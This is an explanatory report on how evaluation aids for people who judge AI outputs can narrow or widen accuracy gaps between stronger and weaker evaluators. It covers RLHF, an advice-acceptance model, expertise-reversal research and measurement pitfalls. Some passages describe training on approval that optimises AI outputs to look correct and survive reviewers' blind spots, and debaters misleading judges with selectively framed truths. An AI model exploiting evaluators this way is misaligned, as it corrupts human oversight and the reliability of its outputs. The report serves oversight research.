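# Unequal effects of checklists, critiques and AI assistance on the people who evaluate AI systems

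## How people evaluate AI outputs and what help they get

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems employ people to judge what those systems produce, and use the judgments to train and test them. An evaluator may be an annotator who labels one answer after another, a lawyer who grades legal advice, or a judge who reads a debate between two AI models and decides which is right. The work is difficult and mistakes affect the product, so developers and researchers give evaluators aids, such as checklists, criticisms written by another model, and search results.

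Studies mostly report an aid's average effect, which is the mean change in accuracy across all the evaluators who received it. This effect can be positive even if less skilled, less motivated or rushed evaluators gain little or get worse, and it can also be positive because they gain the most. These two cases can produce the same average, but they call for opposite decisions about who should get the aid.

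### From a rating to a trained model

The standard way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model on example dialogues until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. They then show evaluators two or more answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads the answers in this last step because the reward model takes the evaluators' place, and its scores reproduce the faults in their judgments.

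The usual reward model is a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If evaluators choose A three times out of four, training moves the difference between the two scores towards ln 3, about 1.1. If 60 percent of them choose the wrong answer, that answer ends up scoring about 0.4 higher, and the next step trains the AI to produce more like it. Random slips by individual evaluators shrink the difference without reversing it, but an error that most evaluators share reverses it.

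Lambert describes several ways for evaluators to express a judgment: five-point scales running from "A much better" to "B much better", eight-point scales that rule out a tie, scores from 1 to 5 for a single answer, and the thumbs-up button that ordinary users see. Developers commonly reduce the finer scales to a plain "A" or "B" before training. The public platform Arena tests models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models. In all these comparisons, the winning answer only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

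AI models and other programs now supply some of these judgments. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a comparison by an AI model costs less than a cent. Programs can also check many answers in mathematics and coding. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are biased but not very noisy. He considers human work still essential for the hardest problems and for the reference answers used to measure everyone else's accuracy.

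Human evaluation of AI outputs is still a large business. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train chatbots for a living, says that about 30,000 professionals work each week through one company, Mercor. One of them, Katya, joined a project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours. On her next project, she graded real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. No program can decide whether an advertisement or a financial analysis is good, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down the criteria.

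### When outputs outrun the evaluator

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the Eiffel Tower, finished in 1889, was the tallest structure in the world until the Empire State Building overtook it in 1931. The answer is fluent and nearly right, but the Chrysler Building had already passed the tower in 1930. A rater with a search engine and five minutes will probably find the mistake, but one with thirty seconds may well approve the answer. If the chatbot had instead produced a forty-page legal memorandum or ten thousand lines of code, five minutes would be enough to check only a small part of it.

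Length is not the only thing that makes outputs hard to evaluate. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that people can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Other tasks, such as deciding what a body of research implies, also lack clear criteria, but human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Training on approval adds another problem because it optimises outputs to look correct to the people who judge them. It tends to remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss, so evaluators' blind spots help determine which mistakes survive. The paper bases this argument on what training selects for and reports no experiment testing it.

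Reviewers also have to cope with the volume of AI output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the quantity of code to overwhelm human review long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Better models do not necessarily make review easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of review capacity, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults, so a more accurate system can be harder to check. The paper also calculates that if AI triples the number of applications reaching an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

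Researchers call the search for a remedy "scalable oversight". Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, who used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022 Bowman and others shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) is stricter, requiring the method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. Some researchers prefer "amplified oversight", since "scalable" may also suggest merely covering many items.

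Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments. Bowkis and colleagues propose choosing tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, treating the expert's verdict as the truth, and measuring how much each form of help improves the non-expert's judgment. The non-expert stands in for all humans, who may one day have to evaluate AI systems more capable than they are. An aid that helps only people who are already good at the task would therefore fail at its intended purpose.

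### The aids

A checklist lists what the rater of the Eiffel Tower answer should check, such as whether each date matches a reliable source and whether the answer addresses the question. A rubric is a checklist with weights or priorities. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. In it, "exactly five" is a hard rule, while engaging language is only a principle. With either a checklist or a rubric, the rater knows to check the year 1931 but still has to find the right date.

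A critique is a short text, now usually written by a model, that describes a supposed flaw, for instance that the Chrysler Building passed the tower first. The rater has to decide whether the criticism is sound, because a model can invent flaws. A suggested label gives only a verdict, such as "inaccurate", sometimes with a percentage for the model's confidence. It is the quickest aid to use and the easiest to copy without thinking. Retrieved evidence consists of passages from an encyclopedia or archive about the buildings' heights and opening dates, which the rater uses to reach a verdict.

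In a debate, one model defends the answer, another attacks it, and a human judge picks a winner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the judge as assessing the arguments rather than the underlying task. This helps if the arguments are easier to follow than the task. But true statements can still mislead the judge, because, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns, the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a person interprets it. For example, a debater defending the false answer could truthfully say that the Empire State Building was far taller than the tower and held the world record for decades.

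An imposed pause is meant to make raters think first, without giving them any new information. The interface withholds the model's suggestion, or the button that submits the rating, for perhaps thirty seconds.

Designers often combine these aids. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten combinations on a fact-checking task. Any aid that conveys a model's opinion can lead to over-reliance, where evaluators follow the aid when it is wrong even though their own judgment would have been right.

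Evaluators also find their own aids. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors hired by OpenAI's suppliers to review ChatGPT prompts lost the work for using AI tools to do it. Researchers who compare "aided" with "unaided" raters therefore cannot assume that the unaided group worked without help.

### Four patterns with the same average

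Suppose half the evaluators in a pool are stronger and half are weaker, where "weaker" means only that their unaided judgments are less accurate. Working alone, the stronger half judge 80 percent of answers correctly and the weaker half 60 percent, so the average is 70 percent and the gap is 20 points. An aid then raises the average to 74 percent. The invented figures below show four ways this could happen.

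| Pattern | Stronger, with the aid | Weaker, with the aid | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even gain | 84 | 64 | 74 | 20 |
| Narrowing | 81 | 67 | 74 | 14 |
| Widening without loss | 87 | 61 | 74 | 26 |
| Widening with loss | 92 | 56 | 74 | 36 |

The average effect describes every evaluator only in the even-gain row. In the other rows, the effect is heterogeneous, meaning its size or direction differs between evaluators.

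An aid can widen the gap between stronger and weaker evaluators without harming the weaker ones. If Δ_S and Δ_W are the changes in accuracy for the stronger and weaker groups, the gap widens when Δ_S is larger than Δ_W, and the weaker group is harmed when Δ_W is below zero. When the average effect is positive, harm to the weaker group implies a wider gap, because the stronger group must have gained. But a wider gap doesn't imply harm, since the weaker evaluators who went from 60 to 61 fell further behind while becoming slightly more accurate. Withdrawing the aid in that case would shrink the gap by making both groups less accurate, whereas it would help the evaluators who fell from 60 to 56.

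An aid's average effect also depends on the mix of evaluators. In the example of widening with loss, stronger evaluators gain 12 points and weaker ones lose 4, so the average effect is negative when weaker evaluators make up more than three quarters of the pool. An aid that improves average performance when a developer tests it on a balanced group could therefore reduce it in a mostly inexperienced workforce. A narrower gap is not always an improvement either, because an aid can also narrow the gap by making stronger evaluators perform worse.

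### What makes an evaluator weaker

Two raters can both be 60 percent accurate for different reasons. When judging the Eiffel Tower answer, one may lack the skill to tell a good source from a bad one, while another may know how to check the answer but lack the motivation to do it. Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, partly captures this motivation.

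A third kind of rater has too little time. In *digital boss*, a first-hand account of AI training work, Salomons (2026) describes timed tasks that the software passed to someone else if he ran over. He considered himself an efficient computer user, and in his earlier government work he had told his staff to double- and triple-check, yet he "had to rush those tasks". This is one person's account, but *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, also lists time pressure among their working conditions, along with inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics. A study that sorted raters by education or general ability would class Salomons as a strong rater, though he may not have been one on timed tasks.

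A skilled, diligent and unhurried rater can still fail on a single item because of a wrong prior belief. Someone who has been sure since childhood that the Empire State Building was the first to pass the tower in height will see the chatbot's answer as confirmation, and may dismiss a correct critique as a machine's mistake.

The last cause is poor calibration, a mismatch between how confident people are and how often they are right. A rater who is certain of everything never checks the evidence, and one who doubts everything defers to bad critiques. If two raters are equally accurate on their own and differ only in calibration, the difference may not show until they get advice.

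### Intervention-generated inequality

Public health researchers met the same problem earlier. In *How and why do interventions that increase health overall widen inequalities within populations?* (2009), White, Adams and Heywood observed that a measure can improve a population's health while increasing the inequalities within it, a result called intervention-generated inequality. They suggested that this may happen partly because many measures rely on people to change their behaviour voluntarily.

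*What types of interventions generate inequalities?* (Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues, 2013) examined systematic reviews from high-income countries to see which measures widen inequalities. It found some evidence that media campaigns and workplace smoking bans widened the differences between socioeconomic groups, and some evidence that tobacco pricing, the provision of resources and structural changes to workplaces narrowed them. For many kinds of measure, data were missing because the original studies had not reported effects by group. A campaign works only on people who notice it, believe it and act on it, whereas a higher price affects everyone who buys tobacco. The link to AI evaluation is so far only an analogy, in which a checklist resembles a campaign and ready-made evidence resembles a provided resource.

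*mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* summarises a model by Veinot and others in which inequality can arise at four points: access, uptake, adherence and effectiveness. If the help is a panel of search results, these correspond to whether the rater has the panel, opens it, still opens it at the fiftieth task, and judges better because of it. In research on AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) audited their own designs for such inequalities in *To Trust or to Think* by comparing people with high and low Need for Cognition.

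Unlike in health, where the people who fall behind bear the harm, an annotator who misjudges the Eiffel Tower answer loses little. The harm falls on whoever later uses the model trained on that label.

Aids may widen the gap between evaluators of AI, but this hypothesis needs testing, and the findings from public health cannot settle it. They give a reason to expect widening where an aid demands effort from the person using it. It is just as reasonable to expect aids to narrow the gap, because an evaluator who gets 40 answers in 100 wrong has twice as many errors to correct as one who gets 20 wrong, and a good hint helps most when the evaluator doesn't already know the answer.

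## Why the same help can raise one evaluator's accuracy and lower another's

Weaker evaluators may have more mistakes to correct, but bad advice can also lead them to change correct answers. Whether the corrections outnumber the new mistakes depends on how good the advice is and how well the evaluator tells good advice from bad. A small model, created for this report as an illustration and not a published result, shows how these two factors combine. It covers aids that convey a verdict, such as a suggested label or a critique.

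### A model of taking advice

Suppose an aid is right on a share *q* of the items. Working alone, an evaluator is right with probability p_R on the items the aid gets right and p_W on the items it gets wrong. The evaluator's unaided accuracy *p* is then

p = q·p_R + (1 − q)·p_W

After seeing the advice, the evaluator accepts it with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong, and otherwise keeps the original answer. Accepting right advice improves accuracy only if the evaluator would have been wrong without it. Accepting wrong advice reduces accuracy only if the evaluator would have been right. The change in accuracy is therefore

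q·a·(1 − p_R) − (1 − q)·b·p_W

The first term measures corrected mistakes and the second measures over-reliance. Advice that matches what the evaluator already thought changes nothing, so *a* and *b* apply only when the evaluator and the aid disagree. Suppose a rater has approved the Eiffel Tower answer and then reads the critique about the Chrysler Building. The critique is right, and *a* is the chance that the rater changes the verdict. If the critique had instead disputed the correct date of 1889, *b* would be the chance that a rater who knew the date was right changed the verdict anyway.

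Some evaluators give way equally often in both situations, because they cannot tell good advice from bad or do not try. With b = a, the change becomes

a·[q − q·p_R − (1 − q)·p_W] = a·(q − p)

An evaluator who adopts an aid's answer on a random fraction a of cases has an accuracy of (1 − a)·p + a·q, where p is their unaided accuracy and q is the aid's. They gain when the aid is more accurate than they are and lose when it is less accurate. If everyone defers at the same rate, the gap between any two evaluators shrinks to 1 − a times its former size. For example, if two raters are 80 and 60 percent accurate, the aid is right 75 percent of the time, and a = 0.4, the stronger rater falls to 78 percent and the weaker rises to 66. Their average rises from 70 to 72 percent, and the gap narrows from 20 points to 12, with 2 of those 8 points coming from the stronger rater's decline.

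Indiscriminate deference can thus explain why aids that supply answers often narrow gaps in accuracy. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, saw gaps narrow among 732 people who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. The AI was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best. It most helped people whose unaided accuracy was low, although poor calibration limited the benefit.

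A more accurate aid does not guarantee better performance. Caplin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Agarwal and others gave radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than about three quarters of them. The radiologists used the AI's predictions, but their performance did not improve because they combined the information incorrectly. In the model, this can happen when *b* is larger than *a*.

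### A higher average with weaker evaluators worse off

An aid can help strong evaluators and harm weak ones only if the two groups respond differently to good and bad advice. In the invented example below, the aid is right on 60 percent of items and strong evaluators make up 60 percent of the pool.

| | Strong evaluators | Weak evaluators | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy where the aid is right (p_R) | 80% | 60% | |
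| Unaided accuracy where the aid is wrong (p_W) | 70% | 55% | |
| Accept right advice (a) | 90% | 60% | |
| Accept wrong advice (b) | 10% | 90% | |
| Overall accuracy without the aid | 76% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Overall accuracy with the aid | 84% | 52.6% | 71.4% |

The strong group corrects mistakes on 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 10.8 percent of items and makes new ones on 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 2.8 percent, a net gain of 8 points. The weak group corrects more mistakes, on 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4 percent of items, but makes new ones on 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.55 = 19.8 percent, a net loss of 5.4 points. The average still rises by 2.6 points.

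The weak evaluators would have scored 60 percent by copying every suggestion and 58 percent by ignoring them all. They scored below 58 percent because they were bad at judging which suggestions to follow.

An aid lowers someone's accuracy when b/a exceeds q·(1 − p_R) / ((1 − q)·p_W). For the weak group this threshold is about 1.09, so the aid does harm once wrong advice persuades them slightly more often than right advice does. For the strong group it is 0.43, because they have more correct answers to lose and fewer mistakes to fix. The strong group gained 8 points only because they could tell good advice from bad. They would have lost 8 points if they had given way in half of all disagreements regardless of who was right.

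### How an aid can make a weaker evaluator worse

An aid may be less accurate than the evaluator on the items the evaluator is given, even if it is more accurate overall. Jain and colleagues tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5 percent and the human majority's was 71.3 percent.

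If the majority vote were a single rater who adopted the AI's verdict in half of all disagreements, the AI would raise that rater's accuracy by about 3.5 points on the full set and lower it by about 5.4 points on the doubtful sentences. Developers who let an AI settle the easy cases and pass the rest to people, as Jain and colleagues did, therefore offer its advice on the cases where it is least reliable. A rater who scores 65 percent on the doubtful sentences may look weak compared with colleagues but still be more accurate than the AI.

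Wrong advice can also be more persuasive than right advice. Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly on 75 percent of questions. Participants working alone picked it 42 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for those who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. But on the questions the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 49 percent without help to 8 percent with it.

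A rough calculation from these averages gives about 0.54 for *a* and about 0.84 for *b*. The average still rose because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones. The AI's mistakes were also hard to notice. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, and when it was wrong, the list left out the correct ingredient, so participants had to look back at the plate to find what the list was missing.

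The figure for *b* probably overstates copying somewhat. Participants chose the AI's wrong ingredient on 64 percent of those questions, and other mistakes account for some of the lost accuracy. In designs that made people think before accepting the advice, the same calculation gives about 0.45 for both *a* and *b*. These figures are averages over all participants, so they show that *b* can exceed *a* in practice, but not that this happens mainly among weaker evaluators.

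An aid can lower a rater's accuracy even when all its advice is sound, because using it takes time and effort, which the formula leaves out. If a checklist takes up time that a hurried rater needed for the answer, and the rater's accuracy drops by 5 points as a result, the checklist's advice has to raise accuracy by more than 5 points to help overall. A rater who gets through the same checklist in a few seconds loses very little accuracy this way.

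How much each of these matters depends on why the evaluator is weak. Someone who lacks skill may be unable to refute a plausible but false critique, which raises *b*. Someone with a wrong prior belief rejects a correct critique, which lowers *a* on that item, so they miss a gain but make no new mistake. Poorly calibrated evaluators give way in the wrong disagreements, while rushed evaluators are harmed mainly by the time the help takes.

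An unmotivated evaluator may accept every suggestion, and by the formula this is a good policy if the aid is more accurate than the evaluator. A good suggested label could therefore help a bored evaluator more than a conscientious one of average skill who second-guesses it.

### Guidance that helps novices and hinders experts

Guidance that helps novices often does little for experts or holds them back, a pattern educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. If the same thing happens when people judge AI outputs, detailed help will tend to narrow the gap between novices and experts, whereas the gap in the table widened.

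*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can consciously handle at once. Novices facing an unfamiliar problem have to search for a solution by trial and error, which leaves little capacity for learning. Guidance removes the need to search by telling them what to do next. Experts already know what to do, but they still have to read the guidance and reconcile it with their own knowledge, which takes up capacity they could have used on the problem.

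In one of Kalyuga's experiments in the review, trainees learned about electrical circuits either from wiring diagrams with embedded explanations or from the diagrams alone. Beginners who had the explanations scored 1.89 standard deviations higher on a fault-finding test, a very large difference. After intensive training in the subject, the trainees who studied the diagrams alone did better by 0.88 standard deviations.

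Yeung and others found a similar reversal with vocabulary help. Fifth-grade pupils understood a text better when definitions appeared directly above the difficult words, but university students did better with a separate glossary at the end.

The result changes when the technique adds mental work instead of removing it. Leahy and Sweller taught primary school pupils to read a bus timetable. Some pupils studied the instructions, while others imagined carrying them out. On the more complex material, beginners did better by 0.71 standard deviations when they studied. Two weeks later, when the same pupils had more experience, imagining was better by 0.80. Kalyuga concludes that exercises meant to deepen thinking can overload people who lack the knowledge to do them. An aid like this would widen the gap between evaluators with less knowledge and those with more.

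Some learners know too little to benefit from either kind of help. Seufert divided students into three groups by prior knowledge and gave them hints on how a scientific text related to its pictures. The middle group improved. The strongest group did slightly worse with the hints, though the difference could have been chance. The weakest group could not use the hints because they lacked the basic concepts. The hints narrowed the difference between the top and middle groups but left the bottom group further behind, which a comparison of only two groups could easily have missed.

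Whether someone counts as an expert also depends on how hard the task is. In a chemistry simulation by Lee and others, pictures of burners and weights helped pupils who knew little science and hindered those who knew more, when they had to consider only two properties of a gas at a time. When they had to consider three, the pictures helped both groups. A rater who needs no guidance to check a date may well need it to check a forty-page legal memorandum, so an aid that hinders strong evaluators on easy items could still help them on hard ones.

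The evidence applies only partly to AI evaluation. Most of these experiments compared two ways of teaching, some with fewer than twenty learners in a group, and measured performance on a later test. An annotator instead uses the aid while making the judgment. The guidance in these studies was also correct, so the results provide little evidence about how novices and experts respond to bad advice.

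### Aptitude-treatment interactions

The expertise reversal effect is an aptitude-treatment interaction, a type of finding that the psychologist Lee Cronbach began to study in the 1960s. An aptitude here is any personal characteristic that predicts success under a particular treatment. Snow (1976), in *Research on Aptitudes*, includes knowledge, personality and even height, which is an aptitude for basketball. An interaction exists when the same characteristic predicts success differently under different treatments. Annotators' ranking by unaided accuracy may therefore poorly predict their ranking when they all have a critique.

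Researchers plot such interactions as two lines, one for each treatment, that show how the outcome rises with aptitude. If the lines differ in slope but do not cross within the range of people studied, the interaction is ordinal. One treatment is then better for everyone, but by different amounts. For example, an aid may widen the gap between evaluators without harming anyone. If the lines cross within that range, the interaction is disordinal, and some people do better without the aid.

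Snow considered the distinction unimportant for theory, since both kinds raise the question of why people respond differently. He added that they can have similar practical implications once costs are considered. An aid that raises weak evaluators' accuracy by only one point may not be worth its cost, even though it lowers nobody's accuracy.

Personality can matter as well as knowledge. In an experiment by Domino, one instructor taught introductory psychology to four groups, two in a structured style that rewarded conformity and two in a style that encouraged independence. Students did best when the style matched the way they achieved most, whether by conforming or by working independently. Other studies found that anxious students learned more from teacher-led classes, while less anxious students learned more from classes with more participation. Evaluators might likewise respond differently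 to a strict checklist for reasons unrelated to their ability to spot errors.

Snow reports that after reviewing this research, he and Cronbach regarded the existence of the interactions as established, but thought that few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching. Many came from short experiments whose results contradicted each other. According to Kalyuga, the evidence is more consistent for interactions with prior knowledge than for those with other characteristics. Predictions about evaluators who lack knowledge are therefore better supported than predictions about anxious or unmotivated ones.

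Snow (1986), in *Lecture 2*, proposed a more general rule about academic ability. When teaching leaves students to organise the work themselves, the mental burden is heavy and results depend strongly on ability. Students of lower ability cannot cope with this burden and lose interest. Setting out each step removes much of the burden, so ability matters less, but high-ability students may do worse under such close guidance because it interferes with their own strategies or bores them.

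The acceptance model also predicts a weaker link between ability and results when everyone follows the same suggestions at the same rate *a*, because the slope of aided on unaided accuracy is then 1 − *a*. But the weaker students in *Lecture 2* gain because they can now manage the work, whereas weaker evaluators in the model gain because someone else's answer replaces theirs.

### Predictions for three kinds of aid

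| Aid | Acceptance model | Educational research |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | Narrows the gap if evaluators follow it at similar rates; widens it if weaker ones accept mostly its errors | Narrows the gap, because it removes most of the work; experts may gain nothing even when it is right |
| Critique | Widens the gap if false critiques convince mainly weaker evaluators; can narrow it if everyone can check them | Narrows the gap if the critique supplies missing knowledge in simple steps; widens it if following the critique is hard work |
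| Checklist | No clear prediction, because there is no verdict to accept; the cost in time may hurt slower evaluators | Narrows the gap if it gives detailed steps; widens it if it only demands more thought |

The two accounts largely agree about suggested answers, at least when the aid is good. An "inaccurate" label beside the Eiffel Tower answer saves the weaker rater from having to find out about the Chrysler Building, but it does little for a rater who already knew. The accounts differ when the label is wrong. Educational research barely covers that case, while in the acceptance model the outcome depends entirely on whether the rater accepts the label.

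Unlike a good lesson, the label also gives a conclusion without the steps behind it. A novice who copies it may judge that item more accurately without getting better at judging the next one.

The effect of a critique is harder to predict because, on both accounts, it depends on how much work the critique takes to check. A critique that points to the words "until the Empire State Building" and links to the Chrysler Building's opening date gives a weaker rater both the missing fact and a way to confirm it. A page of argument about whether a spire counts towards a building's height takes much more work, because the rater has to follow the argument, hold it in mind and decide whether it is sound. A skilled colleague will do this more easily. A study of "critiques" in general could therefore find that they help weaker raters more than skilled ones, or less.

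The wording of a checklist matters for a similar reason. A novice can follow the instruction "Look up the year in which each building opened", but "Consider whether the answer is historically accurate" doesn't help a rater who doesn't already know how to check that. Even the detailed version may not help people who cannot tell a reliable source from an unreliable one, much as Seufert's weakest students could not use their hints. For strong raters, it may interrupt a routine that worked well.

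One finding from AI evaluation fits both accounts. Jain and colleagues report that as their raters improved with practice, search results and evidence stopped helping them, and aids that pushed them towards a verdict became harmful. The raters may have no longer needed the guidance, as the expertise reversal effect suggests, or they may have become more accurate than the aid on those items and so lost accuracy whenever they deferred to it indiscriminately, as the acceptance model suggests.

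Accuracy on the items where the advice was right could distinguish the two explanations. In the acceptance model, right advice can never lower anyone's accuracy, because the term a·(1 − p_R) cannot be negative. If experienced raters become less accurate even on those items, over-reliance cannot be the cause, and the burden of reading redundant help becomes a more likely explanation. If they lose accuracy only where the advice was wrong, they are deferring to it when they should have overruled it.

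## How to measure whether help widens the gap

An experiment that randomly assigns evaluators to work with or without an aid can estimate the aid's average effect with few assumptions. The predictions above are harder to test because they concern differences between evaluators, and nobody can observe how the same person would have judged the same answer under the other condition. Some common workarounds can make a useless aid appear to narrow the gap.

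### What an experiment can estimate

Let Y₀ be an evaluator's accuracy without the aid and Y₁ the same evaluator's accuracy with it. The aid's effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Researchers can ask four questions about these effects.

| Quantity | Definition | Question | Can a randomised experiment answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | Mean of Y₁ − Y₀ | Does the pool as a whole improve? | Yes |
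| Effect by baseline skill | Mean of Y₁ − Y₀ among people with similar unaided accuracy | Do weaker evaluators gain or lose? | Yes, with a separate measure of skill |
| Quantile effect | For example, the lowest-decile score with the aid minus the lowest-decile score without it | How low are the worst scores in each condition? | Yes |
| Share harmed | Proportion with Y₁ below Y₀ | How many people get worse? | Only within limits |

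The change in the gap is the effect of help on people with stronger baseline skill minus its effect on those with weaker skill, Δ_S − Δ_W. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment whose main measure was the gap. More educated participants outscored less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations without an AI assistant and by 0.139 with one. Luck on the test can't change a person's level of education, so grouping people this way avoids a serious problem with grouping them by score. But education is only a rough guide to who is weak at a particular task.

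The share of people harmed is the hardest quantity to estimate. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that even unlimited experimental data cannot determine it, except in special cases such as when everyone in a group gets the same result under one of the conditions. If each person's results with and without a treatment are independent coin flips, the treatment harms a quarter of the people even though its average effect is zero.

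Accuracy with and without an aid limits how many judgments the aid could have spoiled. Suppose evaluators judge 70 percent of answers correctly alone and 74 percent with a critique. The critique may have corrected 4 percent of the judgments and spoiled none, or it may have corrected all 30 percent that would have been wrong and spoiled 26 percent that would have been right. The share of spoiled judgments cannot exceed the share right without the aid or the share wrong with it, whichever is smaller.

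Dividing the evaluators into groups can tighten these limits. In the earlier example of widening with loss, weaker evaluators made up half the pool, and their accuracy fell from 60 to 56 percent. The aid must therefore have changed at least 2 percent of all judgments from right to wrong, even though the pool's average accuracy rose by 4 points.

Researchers could also ask evaluators to answer both before and after seeing the critique, and count the changed answers directly. But asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. It may change how they use the critique, so the count may not apply to evaluators who see the critique without answering first.

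Medical statisticians disagree about which kind of harm matters. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) contrasts an interventionist analysis, in which a treatment is harmful if it raises the death rate in an identifiable group, with a counterfactual one. In the counterfactual analysis, a treatment is harmful if the data imply that it would kill some people who would otherwise have lived, even if it saves more. The interventionist definition is usually more useful for AI evaluation, because a developer can withhold a critique from a group of annotators but cannot know in advance which individual judgments it will make worse.

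### Why a fall in the lowest scores can mislead

Suppose the weakest of ten raters is 55 percent accurate alone and 70 percent accurate with critiques. Another rater trusts bad critiques and falls from 80 percent to 50, while everyone else stays above 60. The lowest score in the pool drops from 55 to 50, even though the rater who started with the lowest score gained 15 points. The lowest decile, the score that a tenth of raters fall below, can also drop when the raters who started at the bottom improve and others take their place.

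*Distributional Impact Analysis* (Bedoya, Bittarello and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with five invented students who take finance lessons. Without the lessons, students A to E would score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1. With them, they score 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The median score rises by 2, but the median individual gain is 1. Student E gains 4 points, moving from joint last to first. One of those points comes from the rise in the top score, from 4 to 5. The other 3 are the difference between the bottom and top scores without the lessons, which Bedoya and colleagues call a mobility effect.

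Comparing quantiles can still put limits on the average effect for people who would have scored lowest without the treatment, as Kaji and Cao (2023) show in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*. Their average score with the treatment must lie between the average of the lowest scores in the treated group and the average of the highest. In the finance example, the two weakest students would both have scored 1 without the lessons. The two lowest scores after the lessons average 3 and the two highest average 4.5, so the weakest students gained between 2 and 3.5 points on average. Their true average gain was 2.5.

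The lower limit equals the average change in the bottom quantiles. If the average of the lowest fifth of scores rises by 3 points, the evaluators who would have been in that fifth without the aid gained at least 3 points on average. If it falls by 3 points, they may have lost up to 3 points on average, stayed the same or improved. The fall shows that they got worse only if nobody changes rank, which an experiment cannot confirm. These limits apply to measured scores, so when each evaluator judges only a few items, some evaluators may be in the lowest fifth partly because of bad luck.

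Quantile effects can help someone choose one treatment for everybody. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) argues that this choice requires only the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, not knowledge of who gains and who loses. A developer can therefore use quantiles to compare how inaccurate its least accurate annotators would be with and without critiques. To decide which annotators should get critiques, it would need to know how the effect varies with baseline skill.

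### Regression to the mean

The obvious way to estimate that effect can show large differences between weaker and stronger raters where none exist. In this method, researchers test raters without the aid, divide them into a weaker and a stronger half, and measure how much each half improves with the aid.

Suppose every rater is truly 70 percent accurate, and a researcher scores each of them on 20 answers without an aid. Luck alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of about 10 points (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), so the lower half averages about 62 percent and the upper half about 78. The researcher then tests everyone on 20 new answers, again without an aid. Luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second, so both halves average about 70 and the 16-point gap disappears. A useless checklist handed out before the second test would therefore have appeared to help the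 weak raters by 8 points and hinder the strong ones by 8.

Regression to the mean affects any measure that combines a stable trait with chance. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found over a century ago that tall parents have children shorter than themselves on average, while short parents have taller ones. *Regressive research* criticises psychologists for selecting participants after seeing their scores. In its example, people in the lowest quarter on one measure averaged 1.28 standard deviations below the mean on that measure, but only 0.35 below the mean on a related one.

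Correlating baseline scores with improvement across all raters has the same fault as comparing two halves. The baseline score is the measure of skill, and it is also subtracted from the later score to calculate improvement. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, note that when two measurements are unrelated and have equal variance, the first has a correlation of −0.71 with the change. The equally skilled raters above would show this correlation even without an aid. In many trials of blood-pressure drugs, patients with the highest initial readings seemed to benefit most, but the pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses.

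More items reduce the error but do not remove it. With 80 answers per rater instead of 20, the lower half would still appear to gain about 4 points. The error always makes the gap look narrower, so a finding from this method that weaker evaluators gained most is weak evidence. If a study finds a wider gap, it does so despite the bias.

### Separate items for skill and benefit

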